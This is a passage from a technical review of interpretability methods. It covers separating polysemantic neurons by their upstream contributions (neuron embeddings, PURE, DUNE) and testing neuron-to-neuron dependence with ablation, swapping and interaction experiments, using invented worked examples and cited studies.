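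Depth may explain much of the difference. Haider and colleagues looked at all 12 layers of GPT-2 and found that the news classes overlapped substantially in the early layers. Separate distributions began to appear around layers 5 and 6 and became more distinct after that. So their results don't suggest that the first two layers of GPT-2 XL would show clear bands, at least for classes of this kind.

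Using whole texts is probably a smaller factor. Haider and colleagues also tried narrower groups, including pronouns, opening brackets, end punctuation, and singular and plural verb forms, and altering only the range again did less damage to the other groups. But the separation scores in Gemma were low for words as well, at .34 for parts of speech and .31 for kinds of names.

Looking only at the top 100 tokens could hide activation bands. If a theme occupied the top 2% of a neuron's activations over GPT-2's vocabulary, it would cover about 1,000 tokens. All 100 core tokens would then lie inside that one band, so comparing them with one another could not reveal it. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that inputs with lower activations are often very different from those with the highest, and that the highest range accounts for only a very small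 percentage of a neuron's causal effect.

A more direct measure of whether a downstream neuron could select the retained tokens is how often a retained token activates the upstream neuron more strongly than a left-out one. If this happens nearly 100% of the time, the retained tokens form a top band, which one positive connection could select. If it happens about 50% of the time, they don't form a top band, but they could still form a middle one. A test for a middle band would be to count the left-out tokens whose activations fall within the retained tokens' range and compare that count with the counts for random subsets. The activations OpenAI released are enough for both calculations.

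## Grouping a neuron's inputs by the upstream neurons that drive them

A neuron's activation level rarely identifies which kind of input produced it. But the activation comes from a sum of contributions from upstream units, and different contributions can add up to the same total. Several methods use this to separate the kinds of input that a polysemantic neuron responds to, such as hairy dogs and mazes for one ResNet neuron. They take the inputs that activate the downstream neuron most strongly and group them by which upstream units produced the response.

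Comparing lists of top tokens works in the opposite direction, starting from an upstream neuron and finding the part of its category that a downstream neuron shares. It misses any upstream neuron that contributes to a token but doesn't have that token near the top of its own list. Sorting by contributions includes these neurons.

### Equal totals from different sources

For one input, multiply each upstream activation by its weight and keep the products separate instead of adding them up. The resulting list is the input's contribution vector:

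c = (w₁x₁, w₂x₂, …, wₙxₙ)

The entries add up to the pre-activation, apart from the bias. Here is an invented neuron with three upstream units, P, Q and R:

| Upstream unit | Weight | Activation on a dog | Activation on a maze | Contribution, dog | Contribution, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| R | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
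| Total | | | | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The neuron activates equally for both pictures, so its activation cannot distinguish them. Their contribution vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.35, because the dog's total comes mainly from P and the maze's mainly from Q. With many pictures, a clustering algorithm can group similar vectors.

One can also calculate a contribution vector for an input that does not activate the neuron. In the legal example, the vector for "patent" might have a large negative entry that the vector for "allegations" lacks, which would reveal inhibition. The methods below mostly use inputs that activate the neuron, strongly or weakly, so they can show how a mixed category is built but provide little information about what keeps other inputs out of it.

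### Neuron embeddings in GPT-2 small

*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) applied this product to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 small. A neuron embedding is the elementwise product of the vector entering the MLP layer and one neuron's input weights. Despite the name, it represents a single input as weighted by one neuron, so the same token has a different neuron embedding for every neuron.

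Foote ran 10,000 texts through the model. For each neuron, he kept the first 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation, rather than the 100 strongest, to capture more of its weaker behaviors. The distance between two examples was 1 minus the cosine similarity of their neuron embeddings. A hierarchical clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the closest groups until no two were within 0.5 of each other.

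The examples for one neuron in the seventh layer formed six groups. Two of them, both about numbers of events, were close together in the hierarchy. For another neuron, examples of a common behavior outnumbered examples of a rare one by almost 50 to 1, so someone who read 20 random examples would miss the rare behavior about two times in three.

To check whether the weights help, Foote repeated the clustering with the vectors that enter the MLP layer, without multiplying them by the weights. The typical distance within groups was 0.21 with the weights and 0.31 without them, and the distance between groups was 0.73 with the weights and 0.63 without them. The weights plausibly help, because multiplying by them shrinks the numbers that the neuron mostly ignores. But each version measured distances in its own vectors, so the figures are not on a common scale. The stopping rule also keeps groups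 more than 0.5 apart in both versions. An independent measure of how alike the examples are would make a better comparison.

The main problem with using a neuron embedding to find upstream neurons is that its entries are dimensions of the residual stream. Every earlier component can add to every dimension, so a large entry does not show which neuron, attention head or token embedding supplied it.

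The grouping can also depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose a neuron reads two dimensions with weights (1, 1), and two inputs have the values (2, 0) and (0, 2). Multiplying each value by its weight gives (2, 0) and (0, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the weights become (1.41, 0) and the inputs become (1.41, −1.41) and (1.41, 1.41). The products are then (2, 0) for both inputs, with a cosine similarity of 1. The rotation changes whether the inputs are grouped together, even though the neuron's total is still 2 for each.

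Rotating a transformer's residual stream like this doesn't change its outputs if all the weights are adjusted to match. MLP neurons can't be rotated this way, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. For a layer-1 neuron in GPT-2 XL, the problem would not arise with a vector that has one entry for each layer-0 neuron (its activation times the strength of its connection to the layer-1 neuron), plus entries for the token's embedding and the attention sublayers. The rescaling factor σ would not affect the cosine similarities, because it divides every entry equally.

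Foote also notes that the method is limited to the token with the highest activation in each example, and that it treats neurons one at a time, so it cannot find features that several neurons represent together.

### PURE and the comparison with activations

PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, does work with upstream neurons. The researchers applied it to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For a downstream activation y and an upstream activation xᵢ, the score is

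Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂y/∂xᵢ

The derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which y changes with xᵢ. For an active ReLU neuron that has xᵢ as a direct input, the derivative is the weight wᵢ, so Rᵢ is the contribution wᵢxᵢ.

PURE takes the 100 images that activate a neuron most, calculates the scores for each, and divides the images into two groups with k-means. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats. A new image belongs to the group with the closer center. The images for one ResNet-50 neuron split into lipstick and boars, and those for another split into printed letters and orcas. Dreyer and colleagues call the groups "virtual" neurons because the network itself doesn't change.

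The researchers compared PURE with an earlier method that clusters the activations of all the neurons in the downstream neuron's own layer. To judge the groups, they cropped each image to the region that mattered for the neuron and measured distances between the crops with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. PURE separated the crops better in all three networks, for every number of groups tested from two to five. In ResNet-101 it did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another image model.

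The likely reason is that a layer's activations reflect everything in the picture. One neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, and some of its pictures also contain airplanes or boats. These change the activations of other neurons in the layer, so the pictures' activations are less similar even though the neuron responds to the same thing in each. PURE's scores include only what contributes to the neuron being studied. Cropping may account for some of the advantage, though, because it removes many of the same distractions from the pictures given to CLIP. Calculating the activations on crops too would show how much.

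Fixing the number of groups in advance causes errors when a neuron responds to more or fewer kinds of input than that number. Some neurons in the study seem to respond to three kinds, which two groups cannot separate. Others respond to only one, such as chains or seashores, but k-means still splits their images into two groups.

### From groups to separate units

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) also built the groups into the network. A channel in a convolutional network is one neuron copied to every position in the image. They used ImageNet's class labels to find channels that matter for two classes, then averaged the upstream contributions for each class. If the two averages had a cosine similarity below 0.5, they counted the channel as polysemantic. One ResNet-50 channel, which matters for digital clocks and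 cauliflowers, had a similarity of 0.47.

They replaced such a channel with three new ones. One omits the upstream connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and another omits those that matter mainly for clocks. Both keep the remaining connections, which would therefore count twice, so the third channel contains only those connections and has a weight of −1, which leaves the total unchanged.

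Across all the polysemantic channels found, the new channel for one class had on average 114% of the original activation on that class's images and −21% on the other's. The new channel for the other class had 125% on its own class's images and −9% on the first's.

### How DUNE divides the weights

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Without Tradeoffs*, removed the need for class labels and for a third channel. Their method, originally named ELUDe and now DUNE, has four steps:

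1. Collect the inputs that most strongly activate a unit. The main test used up to 400,000 image positions per unit, far more than PURE's 100 images.
2. Calculate each input's contribution vector, scale it to length 1, and cluster the vectors with HDBSCAN. This algorithm finds dense groups and leaves scattered points unassigned, so one need not choose the number of groups.
3. Average the vectors in each group, giving more influence to those that clearly belong, and scale the result to length 1. This is the group's representative.
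4. Divide the unit's weights among new subunits, one for each group.

The fourth step handles each upstream unit separately. It compares the sizes of that unit's entries in the representatives, ignoring their signs. A set of groups wins the upstream unit if

ρ × (smallest entry inside the set) > largest entry outside the set

where ρ is a margin between 0 and 1. The subunits of the winning groups then share the weight equally. If no set wins, all the subunits share it equally.

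In the invented example, the dog and maze vectors are already close to length 1 and can serve as representatives. With ρ = 0.5, the weights divide like this:

| Upstream unit | Original weight | Dog entry | Maze entry | Comparison | Weight in dog subunit | Weight in maze subunit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 > 0.1, dogs win | 0.9 | 0 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.45 > 0.1, mazes win | 0 | 0.6 |
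| R | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 < 0.4, no winner | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the dog picture, the dog subunit gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and the maze subunit gets 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. On the maze picture, the two values swap. The total is 1.4 each time, as in the original unit.

A smaller margin makes it harder for a set to win an upstream unit. With ρ = 0.1, P's comparison becomes 0.09 against 0.1, so no set wins any unit and both subunits get the same weights, (0.45, 0.3, 0.2). DUNE tries 20 margins for each unit and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most strongly to its own group relative to the others.

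The subunits also split the bias, here equally. If the bias is −1, the pre-activations on the dog picture are 0.6 and −0.2, which add up to the original 0.4. Applying a ReLU to each before adding would give 0.6 instead, so the sum is exact only if the addition comes before the activation function.

In their study of vision transformers, Bağcı and colleagues divided each of the 768 numbers that an MLP layer outputs, and their upstream units were the 3,072 neurons of the same layer, not neurons in an earlier MLP layer. The outputs go into the residual stream, whose axes are partly arbitrary, so it is not surprising that each output mixes many kinds of input.

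### Comparison with learned features

Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with several sparse autoencoders and a transcoder, which are auxiliary models trained to re-express a layer's activations as learned features. The main tests used the last layer of DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, and the last layer of a vision transformer trained to classify images. The auxiliary models had eight times as many units as the original layer, and the researchers set DUNE to produce about the same number.

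The researchers measured the units' coherence in two ways. The coherence score is the average similarity between the original model's representations of the 100 images that activate a unit most, with more weight on stronger activations. In the other test, three vision-language models compare the top nine images of two units and vote on which set is more coherent. To measure faithfulness, the researchers put the reconstructed layer back into the model and recorded the model's accuracy on ImageNet. They also recorded R², the share of the variation in the original layer that the reconstruction reproduces.

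These are some of the results for DINOv2:

| Units | Coherence score | Comparisons won | ImageNet accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 36.2 | 43% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.9 | 57% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.6 | 56% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Transcoder | 50.4 | 34% | 79.6% | 83.1% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 67% | 84.3% | 100% |

On the classifier, DUNE had a coherence score of 71.1, against 59.2 for the best autoencoder, and won 79% of its comparisons. On DINOv2, a simpler method called semi-NMF did better than DUNE with the judges, winning 78% of its comparisons. Semi-NMF approximates the table of activations as a product of two tables, one with no negative numbers. However, the top images for semi-NMF's units were less alike than those for DUNE's by a separate measure based on CLIP.

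The advantage was less consistent in other models. In ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, DUNE's subunits came fourth of six in the judges' comparisons. The researchers also measured how well the presence of a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. DUNE's subunits scored 18.5, barely above the original units' 18.2, while the best autoencoder scored 33.0.

Results for language models were mixed too. In Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, DUNE divided each unit into about 25 subunits. One unit, labeled "text describing software development and troubleshooting", has separate subunits for font styles, the Middle East and dates in system logs.

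In one test on this model, a language model was given four passages that activate a unit and one that does not, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model succeeded 20.8% of the time for DUNE's subunits and between 24% and 32% of the time for the learned features.

The test counts even weak activations, which puts DUNE at a disadvantage. A subunit gets part of every shared weight, so it responds a little to inputs outside its group, as the dog subunit does to the maze. When the researchers used only passages that reached more than 75% of a unit's maximum activation, the figure for DUNE rose to 38.3%, compared with 42.6% for one of the autoencoders. The subunits' strongest responses therefore seem reasonably coherent, but much of their weaker activity does not.

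### Which parts of DUNE matter

The most useful control split each unit's weights at random, without using the contributions. On DINOv2, this gave a coherence score of 35.7, about the same as the original layer's, compared with 64.9 for DUNE. So the improvement comes from the contribution patterns, not just from having more units. The effect of the clustering algorithm was less clear. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means lowered the coherence score to 52.7, but single concepts predicted activations slightly better, at 35.6 instead of 34.1.

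Another version clustered the layer's raw activations and used the center of each group as a new unit. Its coherence score was 80.1, higher than DUNE's, but single concepts predicted its activations less well (25.7). Bağcı and colleagues point out that the coherence score favors this version because it measures similarity in the same space used to form the groups. DUNE's score is not entirely independent either, since it comes from the model that DUNE divides.

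HDBSCAN determines the number of groups for each unit, but that number depends strongly on the settings. On DINOv2, units had about 4 subunits on average when DUNE used 60,000 inputs per unit, and about 8 when it used 400,000. Lowering the minimum group size from 1,000 to 750 then raised the average to about 11. These numbers are better understood as levels of detail, since they cannot all be the number of concepts in a unit.

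DUNE works for linear layers and for convolutions that read a single position, but not yet for attention heads. Because it divides each unit separately, subunits of different units may respond to the same concept. A full run on one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single GPU.

Leaving out attention matters most in language models, where much of what activates a neuron comes from earlier words. The CircuitLens method in *Circuit Insights* includes attention when it groups the inputs of a learned feature. For each input, it lists the upstream features and attention heads that contribute significantly, and how far back in the text each head reads. It then measures the similarity of two inputs by dividing the number of items their lists share by the number of distinct items across both. If each list has three items and they share two, the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. This measure ignores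 the size of the contributions, but it can distinguish an input that activates a feature through the current word from one that does so through an earlier word.

### Do different concepts take different routes?

All of these methods work only if inputs that represent different concepts reach the neuron through different upstream units. Bağcı and colleagues state this as an assumption, and Dreyer and colleagues assume a unique circuit for each pure feature.

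Some evidence supports this. The random control shows that contributions carry information about what is in an image. Hesse and colleagues also compared their contribution averages with WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. When two classes activated the same channel through clearly different upstream channels, the classes were almost always far apart in WordNet. But most pairs of ImageNet classes are far apart anyway, so to judge this result, one would need to know how often pairs with similar contributions are also far apart.

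The more important check would be to take every channel that matters for two unrelated classes and count how often its contributions differ between them. Hesse and colleagues' definition of polysemanticity cannot provide this count, because it includes only channels whose contributions differ. They acknowledge that their method does not directly apply to other forms of polysemanticity.

The assumption can fail when upstream units respond to several unrelated things. If a single upstream unit responds equally to dogs and mazes and supplies the neuron's whole response to both, the contribution vectors for dogs and mazes are identical, so no clustering algorithm can separate them. Separating them would require tracing the contributions back another layer. Dreyer and colleagues suggest clustering whole circuits as future work.

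Mixed units can still be enough to separate the groups if they are mixed in different ways. Suppose one upstream unit responds to dogs and mazes, a second to dogs and cars, and a third to mazes and cars, with all weights and activations equal to 1. The contribution vectors are then (1, 1, 0) for dogs, (1, 0, 1) for mazes and (0, 1, 1) for cars, which are different enough to give pure groups. The subunits would still be mixed, though. DUNE would give the dog subunit the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), so its response would be 1 to dogs and 0.5 to both mazes and cars.

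Conversely, clustering can split one concept into two groups when different upstream neurons drive the response to different examples of it. A neuron might respond to dogs seen from the front because of upstream neurons for eyes and snouts, and to dogs seen from the side because of upstream neurons for legs and fur. The two resulting groups of dogs correctly describe two ways of activating the neuron, but counting them would overstate how many concepts it responds to.

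In PURE, the upstream neurons' contributions to one ResNet-50 neuron were so similar across pictures of lacewings, a type of insect, that the grouping no longer matched the one CLIP gave. Pictures of buckeyes had a similar effect for another neuron. The similarity of images from a single class can thus outweigh the distinction a researcher is looking for.

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) groups a language model's continuations of a prompt jointly by their meaning and by the learned features that contribute to them. These criteria can disagree, so the method has to balance them. Reporting both for a polysemantic neuron would show whether its groups of inputs differ in meaning, in the upstream neurons that drive it, or in both.

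### What CLIP can judge

CLIP is useful for evaluating groups because it is independent of the network under study. If images in a PURE group are unusually similar by CLIP's measure, the contributions have captured something that another model can also detect. A random grouping would produce this similarity only by chance.

When CLIP is used both to form the groups and to measure the distances, finding larger distances between groups than within them does not by itself show that a neuron is polysemantic. To find polysemantic neurons, Dreyer and colleagues used k-means to divide each neuron's images into two groups by their CLIP embeddings, then compared distances between the groups with distances within them. K-means makes the distances between groups larger even when the images form one continuous cluster. For example, if points are spread evenly along a line of length 1 and the line is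 cut in the middle, the average distance is .5 between the halves and about .17 within them. The gap was larger for a few hundred of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons than for the rest, which identifies the most divisible neurons but provides no natural boundary between polysemantic and monosemantic ones.

CLIP's measure of similarity can also differ from the network's. One ResNet-50 neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dog ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, while PURE's scores for them are similar. A CLIP-based measure would rate PURE lower for this, although PURE probably describes the neuron better. CLIP also tended to sort images by type of object for a neuron that responds to lines spreading out from a center. High CLIP similarity is therefore fairly good evidence that a group has a recognizable theme, but low similarity is weak evidence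 that it has none.

Because their new channels are real parts of a network, Hesse and colleagues could generate images that activate each one as strongly as possible. This method does not depend on another model's measure of similarity. The image for the original channel contained both clock parts and cauliflower patterns. The images for the new channels mostly showed one or the other, although the clock image still contained faint cauliflower patterns. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the two channels still share some connections that their rule did not assign to either class.

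### What an exact sum proves

DUNE's subunits sum exactly to a unit's pre-activation, which is an advantage over learned features. If a sparse autoencoder reproduces 90% of the variation in a layer, the missing 10% may contain something important.

But the sum would be just as exact for any other division of the weights. In the example, subunits with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.1, 0.3) also add up to (0.9, 0.6, 0.4), though neither is related to dogs or mazes. The random divisions in the control experiment also preserve the layer perfectly. So an R² of 100% doesn't show that DUNE has found the right subunits. The evidence for that has to come from the coherence of the subunits' inputs and their behavior on new images.

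The exact sum is also not evidence that the rest of the network uses the subunits separately. Later layers receive only the total, which is 1.4 for both the dog and the maze, so they cannot distinguish the two from this unit's output, although DUNE can distinguish them from the unit's inputs.

The subunits explain why the original unit responds to both dogs and mazes, but a later neuron cannot weight them differently because it receives only their total. Removing the dog subunit lowers that total from 1.4 to 0.3 on the dog picture and from 1.4 to 1.1 on the maze picture. This has the same effect on later layers as lowering the original unit by different amounts on different inputs. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed subunits in this way to steer an image-captioning model. Such an experiment can show that lowering the unit on certain inputs has a specific effect, but not that the unmodified network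 ever treats the two parts separately.

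## Testing the correspondence by changing activations

Two neurons can share their top inputs because both respond to the token's embedding, even if neither uses the other's output. Researchers can test whether the downstream neuron uses the upstream one by changing the upstream activation while the model processes the same token. The embedding stays the same, so it cannot explain a change in the downstream neuron.

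### Four interventions

Researchers can do this in four ways:

- Ablation replaces the upstream neuron's activation with zero or an average value, for every part of the model that reads it.
- Path ablation removes the upstream neuron's contribution from the sum of one downstream neuron and leaves it in place for the rest of the model.
- Swapping in gives the upstream neuron the activation it has on another input, such as its activation on "gun" while the model processes "knife".
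- Restoring starts from an input that does not activate the downstream neuron, and gives the upstream neuron the activation it has on an input that does.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses swapping in to measure whether a component is necessary for a behavior, and restoring to measure whether it is sufficient. The two results can differ. In the knife and gun example, weapons neuron A and kitchen-tools neuron B each contribute 3 for "knife", and the bias is −5, so the output is 1. "Tuesday" activates neither neuron. Swapping A's activation on "Tuesday" into "knife" lowers the pre-activation from 1 to −2, so the output falls to zero. Swapping in B's has the same effect, so both neurons are necessary. But restoring only A's "knife" activation on "Tuesday" raises the pre-activation from −5 to −2, so A is not sufficient. The output becomes positive only if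 one restores both.

### What to put in place of the activation

The replacement value determines what an experiment tests. Setting A to zero removes both "knife" and "cleaver" from the downstream category. But setting A to 3, its average activation on the weapons "knife", "cleaver" and "gun", moves none of them in or out of the category. A therefore affects whether the downstream neuron responds to weapons at all, but not which weapons it responds to.

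Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same contrast in a real small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose the right capital city from two options. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons whose ablation had a large effect. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while ablating 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Ablating the selected neurons also reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions.

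Swapping in these neurons' activations from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The model depended on the signal from these neurons, but there was no evidence that the signal contained anything about a particular city, even though the neurons seemed to carry information about capitals by the usual standards.

An upstream neuron could support a downstream category in the same way. If it activated almost equally on every legal word, ablating it might stop the downstream neuron from activating on "allegations", even though the upstream neuron would not help distinguish "allegations" from "patent".

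### What removing one neuron can show

Removing the direct path from an upstream neuron lowers the downstream pre-activation by the weight times the upstream neuron's activation, whatever the input's category. In the example, removing A lowers the pre-activation by 3 for "knife" and by 4 for "gun", so the effect is larger for "gun", the word the downstream neuron excludes.

The output shows the opposite pattern, falling from 1 to 0 for "knife" and staying at 0 for "gun". With GELU instead of ReLU, it would fall by about 0.89 for "knife" and rise by about 0.16 for "gun". The effect becomes specific to the downstream category only after the activation function.

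This pattern is weak evidence of selection, though, because any change that lowers the pre-activation can produce it. Lowering the bias by 3 would also reduce the activation on "knife" to zero and leave "gun" at zero, even though the bias is the same for every token. So an ablation that mainly affects the retained tokens shows that the upstream neuron supports the downstream response, but not that it determines which tokens get one.

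### A two-by-two test

A better test changes two upstream neurons, separately and together. One of them is A, whose category contains all the tokens under study. The other is B, which might explain why the downstream neuron responds to only some of them. The test has five steps:

1. Use half of A's core tokens to find a neuron B that contributes more to the downstream neuron on retained tokens than on left-out ones.
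2. In the other half, pair each retained token with a left-out token that activates A about equally.
3. Record the downstream neuron's output on each token with nothing changed, with A's direct path removed, with B's contribution swapped for its value on the paired token, and with both changes.
4. Calculate how far the effect of both changes differs from the sum of their separate effects.
5. Repeat the test with control neurons in place of B.

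For the fourth step, one can use the formula that Yavuz applied to pairs of neurons:

I = Δ(both) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Here Δ is the fall in the output after a change, so a rise is negative. If the two effects are additive, I is zero.

Suppose the example also has a control neuron C, which contributes 3 to every token. With a bias of −8 instead of −5, all the original outputs stay the same. The test then gives these outputs:

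| Token | Swap | Nothing changed | A removed | Swap only | Both changes | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knife | B's value from "gun" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| gun | B's value from "knife" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| knife | C's value from "gun" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| gun | C's value from "knife" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping B's values between "knife" and "gun" removes "knife" from the downstream category and adds "gun", but only if A's contribution is still present does "gun" enter. The response therefore depends on A and B together, and B accounts for the difference between the two words. Swapping C's values has no effect, although removing C would stop the downstream neuron from responding to "knife", just as removing B does. Ablation would not distinguish B from C, so the test swaps B's contribution instead.

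For the pre-activation, I is zero in all four rows because the two paths' contributions are added together. In a real model, a clearly nonzero I for the pre-activation would mean that the intervention had changed something besides the two direct paths.

The same procedure can detect inhibition, which the correlations in GPT-2 XL did not include. If B has a weight of −1 and the bias is zero, the downstream neuron responds to "gun" but not to "knife". Replacing B's value on "knife" with its value on "gun" removes the inhibition and raises the output from 0 to 3. In this version, the first step would be to look for a neuron that lowers the sum more on left-out tokens.

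The control neurons should match B in connection strength and average contribution, but have similar activations on retained and left-out tokens. Random neurons are a weaker control, because most of them probably contribute too little to have any effect. The second half of the tokens matters because B was chosen for best separating the first half, and some of that separation may be chance.

Another useful control is to swap in B's value from a different retained token. Yavuz's second experiment shows why. It used two-step questions, such as who the enemy of the main character in *The Lion King* is, which requires identifying Simba and then Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with those from the question that asks only for the main character. Qwen3-1.7B then began its answer with the intermediate name, such as "Simba", on 9 of 11 questions, but never did so when random neurons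 were swapped instead. However, activations from unrelated two-step questions also greatly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from information about Simba.

If swapping B has no more effect than swapping the controls, B does not explain the selection. The next candidate would be the embedding's direct contribution, which one can swap in the same way. The selection could also depend on small differences in many upstream neurons, and testing that would require swapping them as a group.

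### Has anyone tested the pairs in GPT-2 XL?

No published study seems to have tested the GPT-2 XL neuron pairs by changing their activations. Pichat and colleagues base their account of categorical clipping on the activations and connection strengths that OpenAI released. The model is public, so anyone could run the test.

There also seems to be no study that cuts single connections between MLP neurons in an ordinary language model. The closest is *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are". For each example, it estimates the strength of up to 500,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons.

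They compared three ways of estimating this: integrated gradients, which is an older method, and two versions of a newer method, RelP. One version of RelP included the paths that run from one neuron to another through other MLP neurons, and the other left them out. The version without these paths did better than both alternatives. Keeping the 100,000 or so strongest connections by its estimates preserved over 80% of the model's performance on the task.

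But the test removed whole neurons rather than individual connections. It set a neuron to its average activation only when the neuron had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing connections. Every other neuron kept all its connections active, even if few of them were useful. The result supports the ranking of connections as a whole, but does not show what any one of them does.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) isolated direct paths from single MLP neurons to the model's output, but not to other neurons. About 700 neurons accounted for 80% of the direct effect of the 4,587 most important ones. The same kind of experiment could measure the path to a downstream neuron.

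### Swapping image patches

In image models, Gupta and Kumar tested whether the groups they found among a polysemantic neuron's top inputs affect its activation. They first used the 50 image patches that most activate each neuron in two late stages of ResNet-50 to rate how polysemantic the neuron is. Their polysemanticity index is the product of three scores, which measure how well the patches separate into clusters, how well the clusters match class labels, and how clearly CLIP can match each cluster with a description. They rescaled each score against a chance baseline so that chance gives about 0.5, which means a neuron at chance on all three has an index of about 0.125.

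They then chose 10 neurons with high scores and replaced the patch that activated each neuron most in an image:

| Replacement | Change in the neuron's activation |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster | Rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range |
| Patch from the neuron's other cluster | Fell |
| Patch from an unrelated neuron | Fell |
| Patch from the same cluster, placed elsewhere in the image | Almost no change at the original location |

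Changing a different part of the image did not produce a similar increase either. The difference between patches from the same cluster and each control was statistically significant.

This shows that the patch's content affects the neuron, which is unsurprising for patches chosen because they activate it, but not which upstream neurons carry the effect. Changing the image could have changed the activation of every neuron in the network.

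The fall in activation with patches from the other cluster is harder to interpret. Those patches also activate the neuron strongly in their original images, so the neuron should respond to them if it is polysemantic. The fall suggests that the neuron's response also depends on the surrounding image, or that pasting disrupts the response.

The choice of neurons is also uncertain. The chance baseline for clustering rotates the patches' CLIP embeddings at random, but a rotation doesn't change the distances between them. The rotated patches should therefore form the same clusters as the originals, so this baseline doesn't represent chance. The ranking of neurons was not very stable either, since a ranking based on 40 patches instead of 50 correlated with the original at only about .42.

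### Removing a concept from captions

DUNE divides a unit's incoming weights into subunits according to the kinds of input that activate the unit. Setting a subunit to zero is a more relevant experiment. It removes part of the upstream neurons' contributions to one downstream unit, so it is a path ablation of many connections at once.

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, used this to remove objects from image captions. They tested LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images, on 2,955 pairs of an image and an object in it. For each pair, they asked the model a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and estimated how much each subunit favored "yes" over "no". They then suppressed the subunits that favored "yes" and had the model write a new caption.

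The researchers used a language model to judge whether the new caption still mentioned the object, and counted how many of the other objects in the original caption remained. Setting all the selected subunits to zero removed the object in 69% of cases and kept 56% of the other objects. Setting the original units to zero removed it in only 19% of cases and kept 78% of the other objects.

These figures are hard to compare because the interventions differ in strength. A fairer comparison looks at settings that remove the object about equally often:

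| Units | Object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| DUNE subunits | 54% | 67% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 53% | 60% |
| Original units | 55% | 41% |

DUNE's subunits were considerably more specific than the original units and somewhat more specific than the best autoencoder at this level. The original units in this comparison needed a stronger intervention, which set their activation to half its maximum with the sign reversed.

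The experiment shows that contributions grouped by concept can have fairly specific effects on the output. But the researchers chose the subunits separately for each image, so it does not show that the same "cake" subunits work on new images. A control with randomly divided weights, like the one in their coherence test, would also help.

### Unnatural activations

An intervention can put a model in a state that no real input produces. The model may then behave strangely for reasons unrelated to the neuron's usual role. Setting a neuron to zero is fairly natural if its activation is close to zero on most tokens, but not if it is always strongly active, like many of the neurons in Yavuz's first experiment.

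The captions kept 56% of the other objects when the researchers set the selected DUNE subunits to zero, but less than 4% when they set the same subunits to minus half their maximum activation. A caption that has broken down also fails to mention the cake, so the removal rate alone would make the second change look successful.

Swapping in activations from real inputs keeps each neuron's activation within its normal range. The combination can still be unnatural, because there may be no real token that activates A the way "gun" does and B the way "knife" does. Pairing tokens that are otherwise similar reduces this problem.

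### Compensation by other components

When an experiment removes one component, others can take over its role. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this in a task where GPT-2 small has to supply the right name. The model's main attention heads for this task have backups that become active when the main heads stop working. Swapping activations into the main heads had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. The researchers then held various later components at their original values to prevent those components from compensating. This raised the main heads' effect to 1.16, above the backups' 0.60.

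*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by removing the main components and measuring how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows. A backup that does nothing in the intact model can look irrelevant until the main components are removed.

Components can also share a task without any of them taking over. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that favor words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of ablation by KL divergence, which is zero if the model's predictions stay the same. Ablating all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons had almost no effect on most predictions.

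The researchers then switched off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers and tested every subset of the six. Removing any single neuron left the average divergence at 0.06 to 0.07, about the same as with all six present. Removing two particular neurons raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. Testing the neurons one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

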